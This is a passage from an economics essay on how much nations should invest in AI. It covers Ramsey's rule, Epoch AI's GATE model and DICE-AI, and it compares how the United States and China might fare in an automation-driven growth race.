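| 10% | 0.33 | 55% | 2.1 years |
| 30% | 0.19 | 33% | 3.6 years |
| 50% | 0.06 | 10% | 12 years |

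Only a very large risk would stop people from investing, because the return on capital is so high. But the table assumes that investment doesn't change the risk. A country would have another reason to slow down if fast growth made a catastrophe more likely, but a reason to speed up if the main danger were conquest by a faster-growing rival.

### Investing before machines can do everything

Ramsey's rule gives the best rate of investment once full automation has arrived. Epoch AI's GATE model also covers the years before, when someone has to pay for the chips and research that make automation possible. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), divides the model into three modules:

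- **AI development** turns spending on chips and research into effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software.
- **Automation** turns effective compute into AI labour. With more of it, AI can do a larger share of all tasks, and more "digital workers" can work on each one.
- **The wider economy** combines digital workers, people, ordinary capital and a fixed supply of land and resources to produce output. Part of that output pays for more chips and research.

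An imaginary planner for the whole world decides how much output to consume and how to divide the rest among chips, chip research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner has the same aim as in Ramsey's problem.

Expanding the capital stock quickly costs extra. To add capital worth *I* to an existing stock *K* within a year, the planner has to spend *I* + *aI*²/(2*K*), where *a* measures how expensive it is to expand quickly. If *a* is two years, expanding the stock by 10% in a year costs 10% more than the usual price of that capital, and doubling it costs twice the usual price. In GATE, expanding the stock of chips quickly also costs extra.

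Even so, the planner spends heavily on AI from the beginning. The article that announced the model, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), puts the amount at 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Three months later, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) put the figure for 2025 at 24%, or $25 trillion. The five big American technology companies plan to spend about $780 billion in 2026, less than 1% of world output.

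The planner spends so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all their work, reaching full automation six months sooner would be worth about $25 trillion.

In Potlogea and Ho's simulations, growth speeds up well before full automation. It can exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do 50 to 70%. Jones and Tonetti find much smaller gains from partial automation, partly because they set the elasticity of substitution at 0.3, while GATE's default is about 0.6. With GATE's value, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a gain of 87% from unlimited cognitive work, instead of just under 20%.

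GATE has optional settings for some reasons real investors might spend less. One is that companies capture only part of the benefit of their research. When the planner acts as if research were a tenth as effective as it is, initial investment barely changes, probably because most of the early money goes into chips and data centres. Another is uncertainty about how much AI will be able to do. With the research setting still on, a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks lowers initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. Epoch AI's impact report for 2025 gives a figure of more than a fifth under uncertainty, perhaps because the research setting was off.

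A third setting assumes that workers who lose their jobs to AI never find other work. With all three settings on, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks and still passes 30% around full automation.

Potlogea and Ho think these results are at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The evidence is weak, since they also consider GATE's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. GATE assumes that AI can replace people in physical jobs without robots, and that enough compute and research will eventually automate any task. Chipmakers could not come close to delivering $25 trillion of equipment in a year, yet at the default settings the extra cost of hurrying does not deter the planner. A single country would also have less reason to invest than a planner for the world, because people abroad would get much of the benefit of its research.

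Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, get far lower figures because they assume AI has a smaller economic effect. They add AI to DICE, a model of the world economy and climate. In one version, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and income per person grows by about 2.1% a year in the second half of the century. In the other, AI's effect resembles that of the Industrial Revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% in 2100. The best share of output to invest in AI by 2100 is 3.3% in the first version and 5.1% in the second.

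Those shares rise to 3.7% and 12.7% if governments keep global warming below 2°C. Climate policy raises AI investment in the model because unchecked warming damages the economy and reduces what AI capital can earn. In the second version, AI at first draws so much money from other industries that their capital shrinks.

Most of the gap between 3% and 24% comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. A government that expects full automation within a few years could use GATE to justify a wartime level of investment. If it instead expects AI to have about as much effect as the internet did, it could use DICE-AI to justify investing roughly what private companies already plan to spend in the United States.

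### What a rival changes

Binder gives an example of how a country that reinvests more can outgrow its rival. Two equally large economies can each grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year if they reinvest everything. One does, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.4. After two years the first has grown almost fivefold and the second 2.2-fold, so the first is a little over twice as large. After five years it is more than seven times as large. If the second country instead starts reinvesting everything after two years, it stays slightly less than half as large as the first.

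Such a lead may matter less militarily than it seems. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether having twice a rival's GDP could amount to 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. World output has roughly doubled every 30 years, but technology also improved over that time. In Binder's example technology stays the same, so the larger country can build twice as many weapons of the same kind. The extra weapons would help greatly in a long war of attrition, but perhaps not much against a rival with nuclear weapons.

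A lead grows by itself if larger economies grow faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) illustrates this with a formula in which growth speeds up as output rises:

*Y* = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is a country's initial output and *k* determines how fast it grows. Suppose one country starts with an output of 60 and initially grows by 6% a year, while another starts with 40 and initially grows by 4%. After ten years they produce 150 and 67, and after 15 years 600 and 100. The leader's share of their combined output rises from 60% to 86% over the 15 years, although both countries follow the same formula.

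Trade among other countries makes it harder for one country to outgrow them. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded freely with one another, they would together be the larger economy and grow faster. A country without allies would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. Britain's rise took more than a century, which gave other countries time to copy its machines.

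Copying could again be the main obstacle to a lasting lead. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI might direct German workers to build robots in a German factory, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. The American government could forbid such sales, but that would reduce American income and might send customers to Chinese companies. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

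Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models a leader and a follower, with gaps between them in technology, use of AI and hardware that affect one another. In thousands of simulations with different assumptions, some leads fade because the follower copies the leader's technology or the leader cannot expand quickly. Others grow until the follower can no longer compete. This can happen without an intelligence explosion if widespread use of AI provides lessons that improve it or earns money for more hardware. A follower can often prevent or delay such a lead, but only by acting while the gap is small. The model gives a follower a reason to invest early, but it doesn't predict how much the follower would choose to invest, because Sytsma fixes each country's savings rate in advance.

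### When a race is worth its cost

In the contest model of racing companies, two equal rivals each spend a quarter of what winning is worth. If two governments each value dominance at one year's GDP and expect the race to last five years, each would spend 5% of GDP a year. Halving both budgets would save each government 2.5% of GDP a year.

Governments may fear defeat more than they value victory. If winning brings a gain of *V* and losing brings a loss of *L*, the difference between winning and losing is *V* + *L*, and each government spends a quarter of that. On average, each ends up with (*V* − 3*L*)/4. The race therefore leaves both worse off than if it had never begun whenever the loss is more than a third of the gain, but neither can safely stop alone once it has begun.

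This calculation treats all the spending as wasted, but the loser of an AI race would still have its power stations, factories and robots. Rivalry would raise growth if it led a country that reinvests 20% of its output to reinvest 50%, and by Ramsey's rule its people might be better off too. If both countries reinvested everything, they would grow faster still, but neither would gain on the other and their people would have nothing to consume.

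Rivalry is most wasteful in secret research. If two countries each spend $100 billion to discover the same training method, the world gains only one method, whereas two power stations produce twice as much electricity as one. Each country would also spend money on guarding its own project and spying on the other's. An agreement to spend less would save the most if it covered research that both countries were doing, but cheating would also be hardest to detect in secret research.

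Spending less may not make AI safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most human work. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the market is large enough, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on the size of the market. An agreement that only cut budgets could therefore increase the risk. The model is about companies, but governments would face a similar choice between speed and safety.

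### The United States and China

China has a large lead in most of what a self-expanding economy needs, while the United States has far more computing power.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Investment share of GDP | about 21% | over 40% |
| Share of world manufacturing | about 17% | nearly 30% |
| Factory robots in use, 2024 | 393,700 | 2,027,200 |
| Electricity generated, 2024 | 4,300 TWh | 10,400 TWh |
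| Generating capacity added, 2025 | 60 GW | 540 GW |
| Wait for a transformer | 143 weeks | 48 weeks |
| Share of the world's AI computing power | about three quarters | at most a quarter |

The robot figures come from CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. The electricity and transformer figures come from *US vs China*, an anonymous website, so they are less reliable. The gaps are too wide for small errors to matter, though. Most of China's new generating capacity is solar and wind, which produce less electricity per gigawatt than a gas plant that runs all day.

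China cannot use its electricity for AI without chips. Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. The computing used in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, so a gap of that size equals about two years of growth. China could narrow the gap by training across several sites, but it would still have fewer chips in total.

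The balance therefore depends on timing. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that the United States will find enough power for its chips, but says an intelligence explosion in the 2030s would favour China more than an earlier one would. By then China might make many more of its own chips, and its advantage in electricity would matter more.

Heavy industry would matter more after full automation. Construction, machinery and metals dominate Binder's fastest-growing economy. China already makes more than half of the world's steel, compared with about 4% for the United States, so it would have less to convert. If both countries could grow at 0.59 a year by reinvesting everything, and China reinvested 20 percentage points more of its output, it would double in size relative to the United States about every six years. This estimate is rough because today's investment shares include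 the replacement of old capital.

An American lead in AI would offset this only if Americans invested heavily too. Leaving aside the years of conversion, a country that fully automates two years before its rival can nearly double its output in that time if it reinvests 55%, but grows by only about a quarter if it reinvests 20%. CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, lists growth and productive capacity among five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries, and stresses that whoever builds AGI must still put it to use.

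### Whether authoritarian states have an advantage

In their podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in an industrial explosion, so that one could lose the race to AGI and still come to dominate industry. Such a state can hold down wages and consumption to pay for investment, as the Soviet Union did in the 1930s. It can overrule people who object to a mine or a power station, whereas American investors were already worried in November 2026 that voters would stop data centres. It may also find it easier to forbid profitable sales that would help a rival catch up.

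In the contest model, if the same spending does half as much political damage to one government as to its rival, that government spends 44% of the value of the prize and the rival spends 22%. The government that spends more then has a two-in-three chance of winning.

History doesn't show that autocracies grow faster. MIT Technology Review's *Democracy dividend* (2019) describes a study that found that countries that became democratic had a GDP 20% higher after 25 years than they otherwise would have. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (2025) reports that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, with both very good and very bad results. But a 20% gain over 25 years is only about 0.7% a year. In a fully automated economy with a return of 0.59, reinvesting another 20% of output would add about 12 percentage points to yearly growth.

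Autocracies may also waste much of what they invest. The Cato Institute's *No, Autocracies Don't Make Economies Great* disputes the idea that development depends mainly on accumulating capital. It quotes the economist William Easterly, who observed that if this were true, poor countries would earn very high returns on capital. China's recent record fits this criticism. When it invested about 42% of GDP and grew by 10% a year, it spent roughly four yuan for each extra yuan of yearly output. At 5% growth, it spends more than eight. Some of that money went into empty apartments and failed projects such as the Wuhan chip factory.

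But part of the decline comes from adding machines faster than workers, as Solow's model predicts, and full automation would remove that cause. Bad decisions would remain, because officials could still use robots to build the wrong factories. A country that invests twice as large a share of its output as another keeps its advantage unless it wastes at least half of its investment. China probably wastes less than half, although nobody has a reliable measure.

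Weak consumption is a more immediate problem. Chinese households consume about 40% of GDP, compared with 68% in the United States, so Chinese factories depend heavily on exports and further investment. When foreign countries raise tariffs or homebuilding slows, factories compete for too few customers. Chinese producer prices fell for three years from late 2022, which cut the profits that companies need to fund expansion.

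In an industrial explosion, most factories would sell to other factories, so weak consumer demand would slow growth less. Companies would still have to expect those orders to continue, or the state would have to guarantee them. If the state never let consumption catch up, its people would gain little from living in the world's largest economy.

Democracies have also accepted great sacrifices when they felt threatened. In 1943 the United States devoted almost as large a share of its national income to the war as Japan did. If China began to pull ahead, American voters might agree to invest much more, but probably only after they could see the lead. If the economy could double every two years, a two-year delay could leave it half as large as it would otherwise have been.
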